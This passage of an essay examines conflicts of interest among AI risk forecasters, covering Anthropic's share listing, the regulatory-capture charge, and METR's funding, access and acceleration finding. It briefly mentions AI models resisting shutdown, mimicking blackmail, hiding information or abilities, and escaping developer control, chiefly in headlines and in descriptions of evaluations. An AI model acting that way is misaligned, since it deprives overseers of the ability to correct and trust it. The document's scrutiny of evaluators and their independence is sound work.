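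Anthropic will soon have many public shareholders, who can sell on any trading day. One firm that tracks index funds expects such funds to buy up to 30% of the offered shares by the end of 2026. A researcher with a pension in an index fund will then own a very small stake in Anthropic. A few dollars' worth of shares is very unlikely to change a forecast, so that holding alone doesn't make the researcher an interested party.

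Chip firms gain when developers buy more chips, which they do if they expect rapid progress. Some chip firms now also invest in their customers. AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Nvidia and TSMC joined Google and Microsoft in a private purchase of Anthropic shares worth $26 billion in total. Chip makers benefit most from a forecast that AI will advance quickly and safely. If people believe AI is dangerous, the result could be a pause, which would reduce orders, or tighter limits on exports to China. Amodei has asked for such limits since at least 2025, and Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, publicly rebuked him for it, according to Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025). InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei again asked Congress to block shipments of chips and chip-making equipment in his proposals of 30 November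 2026. The ban would reduce Nvidia's sales and hold back Anthropic's Chinese rivals, so each man argued for the policy that suits his own company.

Traders in prediction markets buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, such as a developer releasing a model by a given date. A trader who buys 10,000 contracts at 30 cents pays $3,000. If a widely read forecast moves the price to 40 cents, the trader can sell for a $1,000 profit without waiting for the event. The trader is in a similar position to a shareholder, though usually with much less money at stake and no lock-up period. Some traders also work for the developers and may know the release date or even be able to change it.

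Traders' financial circumstances can distort a prediction market's forecast even when no one is trying to persuade others. A programmer who fears losing work to AI might pay 35 cents for a $1 contract they think has a 30% chance of paying out, because the money would come just when they needed it. Long waits lower prices instead. If the platform pays no interest and savings accounts pay 4%, a trader who thinks an event six years away has a 30% chance should pay no more than about 24 cents. Anyone who reads either price as a probability will misjudge the odds, even though both traders estimated them correctly.

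### Which forecasts pay a developer

A belief that powerful AI is near helps a developer raise money, but the effect of a belief that AI is dangerous is much less clear.

Low estimates of risk should help a company avoid regulation, which would mean that a company warning about extinction is arguing against its own interest. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic warned investors that a serious accident with any company's AI could lead to a public backlash and sweeping rules that would hurt Anthropic's business. Before Anthropic went public, some investors worried about a crackdown by the incoming Democratic-led Congress, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*.

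High estimates may also benefit developers financially, because a model that could attack a power grid sounds like one that could handle a company's accounts. When Anthropic announced its Mythos Preview model, it claimed that Mythos could beat nearly all humans at finding and exploiting software flaws, and it initially gave access only to selected partners, including the US government. Alberto (2026), in *How Anthropic Courted Trump*, argues that the model was the company's most persuasive lobbying tool. The announcement served as both a warning and an advertisement, but its claim was better supported than most forecasts because the partners could test the model themselves.

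The New Republic published a version of the hype charge that is consistent with how options pay off. Its author, a climate reporter, argues that Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, have a business reason to avoid the middle ground between utopia and catastrophe, where AI is a useful and sometimes harmful office product. She compares their policy proposals with those of oil companies, which backed a global carbon tax that nobody had a practical way to introduce. She concedes that oil companies spent years playing down the dangers of their product, whereas Amodei and Altman have been among the loudest people describing the dangers of theirs.

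Another theory is that developers want a slowdown because they can't afford the race. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* mentions it as one of the "corporate conspiracies" that distract people from the risk. The theory would explain why a developer might want everyone to slow down, but not why it would choose to say that its product could kill people.

Simple arithmetic shows why the two sides can agree on the facts and disagree about the motive. Suppose a warning adds *A* to a developer's value by making its technology sound powerful, and raises the chance of regulation by *q*. The regulation would cost the developer *C*, but would also hold back rivals, which is worth *G*. The warning changes the company's value by

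*A* + *q*(*G* − *C*).

Suppose *A* is $5 billion, *q* is 10 percentage points, *G* is $20 billion and *C* is $80 billion. The warning costs the company $1 billion. If its lobbyists get the rules written so that *C* falls to $40 billion, the same warning gains it $3 billion. So the best place to look for self-interest is the wording of the rules a company requests.

### The charge of regulatory capture

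Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of the officials who are supposed to regulate it. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) gives the example of the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which approved no new airlines for the main routes in 40 years.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and formerly President Trump's AI czar, is the best-known person to accuse Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture. Freedom Bunker, a partisan site that sides with him, traces the charge to a podcast in May 2025. Sacks said there that job losses and uncontrollable AI were legitimate worries, but that Anthropic was exaggerating them beyond the evidence and had an agenda. In October 2025 he accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In August 2026 he predicted that testing models before release would create a queue like that at the "DMV",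 the American driving-licence office. A month later Amodei published his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called on the big developers to slow down together. Sacks said the developers wanted to suspend competition law and form a cartel.

The economic argument behind the charge is that audits have a fixed cost. Suppose an audit costs $10 million a year. Anthropic, which took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, would hardly notice, but a start-up with annual revenue of $20 million would lose half of it. Anthropic answers that the bills it has supported exempt smaller developers. Amodei added in October 2025 that start-ups are among its most important customers, so it would make no sense to harm them, according to MEXC's *CEO Anthropic membantah 'klaim tidak akurat' dari czar AI Trump David Sacks*. The exemption is a good answer to the concern about start-ups. The customer argument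 is weaker, because a company can want start-ups to buy its models and still not want them to build competing ones.

The Townhall column names Meta as the rival with the most to lose. Meta made over $60 billion in profit last year and can afford any audit. A power to block releases would threaten it more than audits would, since Meta gives some models away and nobody can withdraw a model once other people have copies. The column also emphasizes that Amodei's essay did not mention product liability, which would cost a large developer more than a small one. His November proposals, however, would leave companies liable for harm under existing law even if they comply with the new safety rules. This adds no new burden, but a company that had captured its regulator would presumably ask for protection from lawsuits.

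Anthropic's draft bill is more revealing than the essays. According to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026), which drew on reporting by Politico, the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would also have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model's development or internal use, and the bill could override stronger state laws.

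Few start-ups will build anything that meets such a high threshold, so this is an odd bill for a company trying to burden its rivals with regulation. It looks more like an attempt to reduce *C*, the cost of regulation to Anthropic itself. Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft was a partial translation of ideas the company had promoted for months, and that the company would revise the part on state laws. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger on the safety side of the debate, was not satisfied. He wrote in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the draft was nowhere near the "very strong federal standard" that Anthropic had said it would require before overriding the states.

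In his November proposals, Amodei asked for a federal minimum that states could exceed. Sacks responded by asking whether Amodei knew what his own lobbyists had been pushing for. Sacks and Mowshowitz agree on this point, although one wants much less regulation and the other much more. The gap between the essays and the draft bill is evidence that money influences what Anthropic asks for, but it doesn't show that Amodei overstates his own estimate of the danger.

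An Associated Press analysis from September 2026, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, considered the companies' motives more broadly. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, said the warnings seemed meant to win over investors before the companies listed, and that safety would give them a reason to build a "moat" around the industry. Sarah Shoker, former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms such as military AI. Conrad Stosz, former head of the US government's testing centre for AI, said the companies wanted to set their own terms and choose their own evaluators, and weren't asking for more oversight from the centre.

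Rolfes and Shoker gave opinions about motive and effect, and neither offered a document in which a company plans any of this. Readers can check what Stosz described. Anthropic told the AP that it has called for regulation for years, and OpenAI pointed out that it had paused training its most advanced models, which is expensive.

The accusers have stakes too. Sacks, a venture capitalist, could lose money if rules slow the start-ups he funds, and he spent months defending a government policy he had helped make. PitchBook sells research to investors, but it doesn't obviously gain from a cynical view of AI safety. Stosz works for Transluce, a laboratory that tests models for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Transluce could win work if developers let in more outside evaluators, so his doubts about their plans run against his employer's interest and deserve more weight. Goble (2026) reports in *AI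 Guardrails Aren't Just About Safety. They're About Who Gets to Decide* that the investor Michael Burry has dismissed the warnings as "hype and puffery". Saying so could make him money if he has bet against AI shares, or lose him money if he owns them. Anthropic's defenders need the same scrutiny. When Reid Hoffman called the company one of the good guys, he disclosed that his venture firm had invested in it.

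### Scott Alexander's reply

In October 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander argued on Astral Codex Ten that the stories about hype, distraction and capture are all "clearly false". Alexander has a stake too, since he co-wrote *AI 2027*, a much-discussed scenario of very fast AI progress, and would like it to look sensible. His argument has three premises.

He first claims that experts who aren't affiliated with big AI companies are just as worried as those who are. His main evidence is a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research. He also cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, and people who left AI companies to warn about them.

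This shows that people can be worried without owning shares in Anthropic. It also makes the executives' motives less important, because a reader who distrusts Amodei can ignore him and still find a serious risk in the survey. But the survey covers only one side of the comparison in "just as concerned", and up to half of the researchers gave less than 10%. The people who left are also a mixed group. Hinton worked at Google for a decade before he resigned in 2023, and former staff may keep their vested shares, although a few gave up equity to speak. Academics and nonprofit staff can also have stakes other than shares. Townhall's column points out that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, both early investors in Anthropic, fund much of the AI safety movement.

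Alexander's next premise is that the leaders voiced these worries before they had AI companies. In October 2013, when Amodei didn't work in the technology industry, he debated the dangers of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of AI safety. In February 2015, ten months before he started OpenAI, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" and asked for regulation. Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014. His case supports the premise slightly less well than Alexander suggests, because he had already invested in the AI company DeepMind before Google bought it that year.

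For Amodei and Altman, the dates are good evidence that their present equity did not create the belief, but they don't show that it has no influence on how often they express the belief, or to whom. An executive who has sincerely believed in a 20% risk since 2013 can mention it to legislators when a helpful bill is under discussion and leave it out of sales meetings. Amodei told Big Technology in 2025 that he wanted to speak "more forcefully, more publicly" as powerful AI came closer. Both a sincere person and someone who had noticed that the warnings were good for business would probably do that.

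One way to look for selective publicity is to compare what a company tells different audiences. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic told prospective shareholders its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", so it did not reserve the warning for Congress. But most companies list many risks in a share prospectus, because leaving one out invites lawsuits and including one does little harm. Anthropic's list ran to 93 pages and SpaceX's to 38. How a company uses its time and computing power is harder to fake. Anthropic disclosed that safety work took up about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in one week of July, according to Hindustan Times' *May resist shutdown, mimic blackmail, hide info*. In November it put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The delay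 looks like stronger evidence than the 6% that Anthropic believes its own warnings, although safety research may simply need less computing power.

Alexander's last premise is that the plots, if real, would be "incredibly dumb". The politics of late 2026 give this some support. Members of Congress were proposing heavy taxes on AI companies and a halt to frontier development, neither of which any developer would want. Mowshowitz's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* cites a poll in which nearly eight in ten Americans favoured slowing or stopping AI development. A company that frightens the public can't then count on getting the mild rules it has drafted. Mowshowitz adds that the companies discourage their staff from talking about extinction, which would be a strange policy if such talk helped sales.

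But a company could still have adopted a foolish plan. A company would also discourage staff from speaking if it wanted the warnings to come only from its chief executive, alongside its preferred remedy. The warnings evidently didn't ruin the listing, since Anthropic's shares closed 17% above the offer price on their first day, two months after Amodei's essay. That doesn't show that the warnings helped, because investors had marked down their valuations during the autumn after a briefing on the company's finances and a fall in technology shares.

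The larger problem is that this premise rules out only a deliberate scheme, and motivated reasoning can occur without one. An executive could sincerely believe that AI is dangerous and also come to believe that it is safest for a careful company like his own to stay ahead. Alexander has a strong case that Amodei and Altman did not invent the danger to sell shares, but he has much less to say against the suspicion that their shares affect which remedies they find convincing.

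### Huang and LeCun

People who dismiss the risk rarely have to answer the same questions. In a phone call he took on stage at a conference, Huang told Trump that alarmism about AI had been excessive and that companies could choose to pace themselves. He resigned from Nvidia on 12 November 2026, but most of his wealth is presumably still in its shares. Forbes had estimated that wealth at $154.4 billion three days earlier, according to Nairametrics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns as company appoints Colette Kress interim CEO* (2026). That is several times any Anthropic founder's stake.

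Alexander's premises are a weaker defense of Huang than of Amodei. Some people with no shares in a chip firm agree that the alarm is excessive, so Huang's view doesn't need a financial explanation. But his 33 years running Nvidia leave no earlier period when he might have said the same thing without a stake. It would also make commercial sense for a chip seller to play down a danger that might lead governments to restrict chips. It is much clearer which view serves Huang's interests than which serves Amodei's, so Huang's reassurance is weaker evidence, though it may still be correct.

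Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, isn't worried about the danger from AI. Alexander mentions in a single line that LeCun runs a $3 billion AI company, implying that LeCun has a financial motive for his view, but spends the rest of the essay denying that Amodei has one. The same defence is available to LeCun, who was dismissing the danger years before he founded the company. He was working for Meta at the time, however, and Meta also had reasons to prefer light regulation. His company is developing an alternative to large language models, the technology behind Claude and ChatGPT, so he gains if investors believe that those models will hit a limit. His financial interest therefore bears more directly on his forecasts about capabilities than on his view of the danger.

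### Equity among safety staff and in the family

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had spent years writing about the chance of an AI catastrophe, announced in November 2025 that he was leaving the grant-maker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic. The exchange under his post was about a conflict of interest that applies to many of his new colleagues, since safety staff may hold equity in the company whose risks they assess.

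Suppose a safety researcher has $2 million in shares and is deciding whether a test result is alarming enough to report. Reporting it would delay a model by six weeks and lower the share price by 1%, so the researcher would lose $20,000. That is probably not enough to make many people hide a danger they were sure of, but it could matter more when the result is ambiguous, as it did for the forensic experts scoring psychopathy. Colleagues offer limited protection if they all own shares too, because their errors would lean the same way and averaging their opinions would not remove the bias.

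Equity can also encourage caution, because the shares will fall if the researcher misses a flaw and the model causes a scandal. This incentive works best for moderate accidents that are easy to trace to the company, and badly for the catastrophes that worry Carlsmith most. A company can't lose more than it is worth, however much damage it does to other people, and human extinction would end share trading altogether.

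Selling the shares would remove this stake, but because of the lock-up, even an Anthropic employee who wants to sell needs many months to sell them all. Estimates that a researcher published before joining also help, because they give readers a baseline. If Carlsmith's estimate of the danger fell sharply after he joined, readers could compare it with his earlier work and ask which new evidence had changed his mind. They can't do this for someone who joins a developer straight from university.

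Holden Karnofsky's case is harder to classify. He co-founded Open Philanthropy, writes about AI risk and now works at Anthropic. He has told readers that he is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and has financial exposure to Anthropic and OpenAI through her. She kept 238 million shares after the listing, worth $19.8 billion at the offer price. A rule that covered only a forecaster's own shares would have missed nearly all of this exposure. US rules for federally funded health research also count the holdings of a spouse and dependent children. Anthropic's prospectus likewise includes Karnofsky's options and stock units in its figure for Amodei.

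Karnofsky's disclosure was useful because few readers could have guessed either interest from his job at the time. They learned that he had a stake, but not how large it was, and they still could not tell which way to correct his forecasts. If he gives a high estimate of the risk, some critics will read it as an advertisement for Anthropic and others as an admission that costs his household money. Even if his wife owned no shares in Anthropic, he would have reasons not to embarrass her company.

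## Career and funding stakes: safety researchers and evaluators

Many people who forecast AI risk own no shares in a developer but still have a salary, a grant, early access to models or a reputation that an unwelcome forecast can jeopardize. The size of the stake is roughly how much the forecaster would lose by publishing the opposite conclusion.

A safety researcher on a one-year grant who concludes that AI poses little danger could lose the next grant, because that conclusion gives the funder a reason to spend the money elsewhere. Extreme forecasts of danger can also put funding at risk. A funder who expects AGI in six months won't pay for a five-year research programme, and one who thinks catastrophe is certain has no reason to fund safety research. A safety researcher's income is most secure if funders believe that the danger is serious, a few years away and possible to reduce.

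Evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities, have a similar interest in the public taking AI seriously. They also depend on developers, because although anyone can test a released model, only the developer can provide an unreleased one or the records of how it was trained. Evaluators might therefore tend to be alarmed about AI in general but tactful about the company whose model they are testing.

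Forecasting organisations depend on grants and commissions, and a forecast that nothing much will happen before 2060 gives clients little reason to order an update next year. Academics with a rival research programme have the opposite interest. They need students and grant committees to doubt large language models, much as LeCun's company needs investors to doubt them.

Well-known sceptics have a reputation to protect. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in 2022, writes a newsletter that many people presumably read for its scepticism. If he announced that AGI was two years away, he might lose some of them. But he was criticising neural networks decades before he started the newsletter, so it can't have created his opinion. Writers on both sides have made it harder for themselves to change their minds by the titles they gave their books. Emily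 Bender and Alex Hanna called their 2025 book *The AI Con*, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called theirs *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

### The charge that funding rewards alarm

*The AI Timelines Scam* (2019) is the best-known version of this charge from inside the field. Its author, Jessica Taylor, had worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety nonprofit. She argued that people who say AGI is near raise more money than people who say it is far off. One of her examples was the Human Brain Project, whose founder said in 2009 that he could simulate a human brain within ten years. The project later won European backing of roughly a billion euros.

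Taylor also described an AI organisation that expected AGI within about 20 years but kept many of its reasons secret, saying that publishing them would help someone build AGI sooner. The secrecy may have been sincere, but outsiders could not refute the undisclosed reasons or tell whether they were any good.

In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that AI risk experts are "paid to be doomers". He borrowed an old comparison with Prohibition, which Baptists supported out of conviction and bootleggers supported because they sold illegal alcohol. His main bootleggers were chief executives seeking regulatory capture, but he also included people whose universities, think tanks or campaign groups pay them to criticise AI.

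The bootlegger comparison fits the executives better than the researchers. A bootlegger makes money once a ban is in place, whereas a researcher on a safety grant is paid while funders are worried. A complete and lasting ban on advanced AI would leave evaluators with very little work. Andreessen has a stake too, since his firm invests in AI start-ups that regulation could burden.

Readers of Taylor's essay objected that someone could write an equally persuasive one about the opposite bias. Such an essay could point out that professors risk ridicule if they predict AGI in five years, but will have retired before anyone can check a prediction of 50 years. It could add that AI researchers don't want to believe their work endangers people, and that companies want to avoid attracting regulators. Taylor answered that she could not have written the opposite essay without lying, and that courts don't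 refuse to hear a case because a clever lawyer could argue the other side. She is right about courts, but they also hear the other side before they rule, and her essay didn't try to measure which bias was larger. One critic proposed a survey asking AI researchers what they would feel uncomfortable saying. This would at least show the direction of social pressure, although researchers may be unaware of other influences on their judgment.

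Scott Alexander's *Against Lie Inflation* (2019) objected to her vocabulary, because words like "scam" and "lie" lose their use if they also cover honest bias. Her evidence fits motivated reasoning and selection effects better than it fits shading, since funders who already believe AGI is near tend to choose applicants who agree.

Another reply is that many safety researchers could earn more at a developer. METR, the nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, has said that it competes with developers for staff and that the pay developers offer limits its hiring. Suppose an engineer earns $200,000 at a nonprofit and could earn $600,000 at a developer. An engineer willing to say anything for money would take the developer's job. This answers the accusation of greed well, but only for people a developer would hire, and many policy writers and campaigners have no such offer. Even the engineer may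 care more about keeping colleagues' respect than about the extra $400,000.

Funders' behaviour is more direct evidence. In 2023 Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder of AI safety work, ran a $225,000 contest for essays that might change its views on AI. The two first prizes went to an essay arguing that financial markets did not expect transformative AI soon and to a rebuttal of a well-known argument for expecting a sudden loss of control. A second prize went to *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*. So Open Philanthropy did pay people for arguing against alarm. But the prizes were tiny compared with its ordinary grants, and winning an essay contest doesn't show that someone could build a career on disagreeing with the funder.

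### METR and its donors

METR is the best case for testing these arguments because it has published a good deal about its own ties, and its critics have published even more. According to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, Beth Barnes left OpenAI in 2022, partly because she thought a neutral third party should develop tests for AI models. She described herself as one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees. Her project began inside the Alignment Research Center, a safety nonprofit, and became independent as METR in December 2023.

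On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* named METR as an example of the outside evaluators that developers should let in. Two days later, the Substack author Bass (2026) said he had audited Anthropic's finances and called for a Congressional investigation. His post claims that METR depends on the growth of Anthropic's shares, that the same money pays for alarming journalism, and that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll". Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* cited nearly five million views for Bass's report but did not check its claims. Infobae, an Argentine news site, reports that David Sacks also questioned METR's independence, but adds that there is no evidence that METR acts on Anthropic's instructions.

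The payroll claim is wrong if Bass means it literally. METR says that it is funded by donations, apart from a small contract with the European AI Office, and has never accepted funding from AI companies. In a policy that Protos quotes, METR adds that it has never been paid for assessments that identify a company. METR's first large grant, announced in its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), was about $17 million of the $38 million that a group of philanthropists gave to a joint project with RAND. In August 2026 METR said it had raised $71 million in six months. Protos doubles this to get an annual rate of $142 million, which assumes that donors will give as much in the next six months.

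METR's *Why donate?* also says that METR cannot accept gifts made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction. Its earlier position allowed such gifts if they did not come from senior employees and made up less than half of METR's funding. The ban does not mention investors or former employees who kept their shares.

Bass's argument therefore depends on the investors, mainly Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Forbes reported that Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved a stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025. It later put the donated stake at no more than 0.8% of the company, worth at most $7.7 billion at the May 2026 valuation of $965 billion. Moskovitz says the shares are entirely in the foundation and bring him no personal benefit.

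No published documents trace this money to METR. Bass says the shares belong to Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, and make up most of its portfolio. The foundation's latest available tax filing reports assets of $10.1 billion but groups private holdings into broad categories, so it doesn't name Anthropic. Good Ventures is the founding partner of Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, wrote that the shares did not literally go to his organisation.

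In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) reconstructs a more specific route by which Coefficient's money may have reached METR. Coefficient funded the Alignment Research Center before METR split from it. More recently, METR received $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient had funded. SE Gyges suspects a tacit understanding that the money would end up at METR, but admits this is unproven. If the $71 million includes that grant, the grant makes up about 14% of the total.

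Suppose the foundation does hold $7.7 billion in Anthropic shares and does pay for part of METR's work. A METR report that raised Anthropic's share price by 1% would make the foundation $77 million richer. If the foundation gives away 5% of its assets each year, it would have about $3.9 million more to give. If METR got 2% of that, it would gain about $77,000 a year, less than the cost of one researcher. Anthropic's collapse would matter much more, but few METR reports could plausibly cause or prevent one. METR has more reason to worry about whether its funders approve of its work than about the value of their shares.

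Bass largely overlooks donors with a more direct connection to METR. METR's list of supporters includes individuals from Jane Street, a trading firm that bought Anthropic shares from the bankrupt crypto exchange FTX. It also includes donations that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended. Most of that fund's money has come from Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. These donors may care far more about AI safety than about their shares, but connecting them to METR doesn't require alleging a secret understanding.

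The charge about journalism is partly documented. Coefficient's records list $3.7 million in grants to the Tarbell Center, which supports reporting on AI. Tarbell acknowledges that Coefficient supplied most of its funding as of 2025, but says donors don't control the reporting. Bass alleges that the grants are part of a machine for promoting Anthropic, but a funder that sincerely fears AI would make the same grants.

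### Tokens, access and friends

METR also accepts free tokens from developers. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and developers charge customers by the token. SE Gyges argues that a gift of tokens worth millions is not very different from cash, since tokens are the main thing these companies sell. METR calls the amount significant but does not publish its value.

Donated tokens are only partly like cash. They save METR money it would otherwise have to raise, but METR can't pay salaries with them, and it uses some of them to find faults in the donors' products. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon have also provided access and tokens, so this support gives METR a reason to stay on good terms with the whole industry but no particular reason to favour Anthropic.

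Access to unreleased models and internal data is harder to replace, because METR can't buy it elsewhere. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and internal access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish without prior approval, although Anthropic can redact some categories of information. Protos had reported in September that the agreement would last eight weeks. Anthropic would have to agree to any extension, and SE Gyges points out that a company can remove an evaluator who annoys it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should be independent operationally as well as financially, which is difficult when the company controls their access.

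METR disclosed the personal ties, so they are not in dispute. In a passage that SE Gyges quotes, METR says that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some developers' staff. Several METR employees used to work at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and others came from Coefficient. Holden Karnofsky, the Open Philanthropy co-founder who is married to Anthropic's president, also appears in the acknowledgements of some of METR's early work.

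SE Gyges compares METR with an accounting firm, where an auditor who had lived with or dated someone under audit would have a conflict of interest. By that standard, METR would often have to recuse itself. But accounting is a large profession, so firms can find another auditor, whereas very few people can tell whether a frontier model is hiding its abilities. If an evaluator excluded everyone with friends at a developer, it might have nobody competent to do the work. SE Gyges suggests that METR instead pay an accounting firm to review its conflicts in public, which would be cheap and would not require replacing anyone.

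In its conflict-of-interest policy, METR promises to reduce conflicts where possible and disclose the rest in its assessments. That is a reasonable answer to critics who accuse it of hiding its ties, but it doesn't address SE Gyges's main objection, which is that a disclosed friendship can still affect someone's judgment.

### The finding that Anthropic had sped up

On 5 November 2026, two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside the company. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR guessed that using AI in the research itself caused about 80% of the acceleration.

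Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this index grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration.

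METR's ties would have pushed this estimate in different directions.

| Link | Likely push on the estimate | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Donors who worry about AI risk | Up | Faster progress makes their cause look more urgent |
| Donors with Anthropic shares | Unclear | The finding makes the company look capable, but also invites regulation |
| Free tokens and access | Slightly down, if at all | Anthropic's public risk report had implied less acceleration |
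| Friends at developers | Probably up | They see AI speeding up their own work and say so |
| METR's need for work | Up | Rapid progress increases demand for evaluators |
| Staff members' earlier forecasts | Down | A high estimate means admitting a mistake |

The row on tokens and access depends on what Anthropic wanted METR to find, which is uncertain. METR compared the company's August risk report with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to Scripps News. An evaluator anxious to please its host would probably have left that sentence out. But Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, so the finding can't have been very unwelcome. Anthropic had already published an estimate of 1.7 times with its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure was higher because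 it included unreleased models.

The staff's earlier forecasts are better evidence that METR was not trying to reach this result. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Ryan Greenblatt, who now appears on METR's staff list, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz was surprised that the team had not expected more, since people inside the companies had been saying for some time that progress was accelerating.

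METR also had a much more alarming number available from informal Slack polls, in which Anthropic employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR called this very weak evidence because the employees had put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that used a staff survey to support its argument about automated research. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

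The May review is a good reply to Bass, because METR criticised the company that supposedly controls it. It doesn't answer the charge that funding rewards alarm, since the criticism made Anthropic's reassurances look weaker. METR's 2025 experiment is some evidence against that charge. Experienced software developers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster. That result would have disappointed a funder who wanted evidence of imminent danger, yet METR still advertises the study to donors.

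Readers can't check much of the November result. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He says the details are commercially sensitive and could give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster.

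This closely resembles the secrecy that Taylor complained about in 2019, except that outsiders have now seen the evidence and, according to McCandlish, were fully free to reach their own conclusions. But the redactions also make METR's ties matter more. If the data were public, a hostile statistician could redo the analysis, and readers would not need to consider those ties.

Bass's theory that METR serves Anthropic's interests doesn't explain the finding well. METR said the company's public report understated the acceleration, and the finding could have either raised or lowered the share price. Some influence from donors' concerns is harder to rule out, because the result would make their cause look more urgent. However, the staff had expected less acceleration and dismissed the most dramatic evidence they were given. The estimate deserves a fair amount of trust, but its margin of error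 is wide, more because of the redactions and the choice of tasks than because of METR's funding.

### When the developer pays

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, does the opposite and generally asks the organisations it works for to pay the market rate, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It refuses work if the fee depends on the result, and it takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. Anyone with a financial interest in an organisation must stay out of its evaluation.

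With a fixed fee, an evaluator's pay for the current job doesn't depend on the result, but the evaluator still has an incentive to please the client in order to win the next contract. If that contract is worth $500,000 and a critical report lowers the chance of renewal from 80% to 60%, the report costs the evaluator an expected $100,000. Having many clients weakens this incentive, but there are only a few frontier developers. METR avoids the problem by taking no fees, but it depends on donors. Apollo became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, in January 2026, so its owners may also gain if demand for evaluations grows.

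Apollo's rule on financial interests is clearer than any rule METR could write about friendship, because an employee either owns shares or doesn't. But none of Apollo's four published rules mentions personal ties, which METR discloses. An evaluator could follow both sets of rules, but it would still need someone to fund it.

Anthropic also pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is so large that one evaluation contract can hardly matter to its finances. But it also sells services based on Claude, and offending Anthropic could endanger that business, which may be worth more than the fee.

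The dispute over the FrontierMath benchmark shows how secret funding can mislead readers about a test's independence. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, released this set of very difficult mathematics problems in November 2024. Existing models solved under 2% of them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had scored about 25%, and Epoch revised its paper the same day to acknowledge OpenAI's support. For about six weeks, readers had treated FrontierMath as an independent test without knowing that OpenAI, which had a model to promote, had paid for it.

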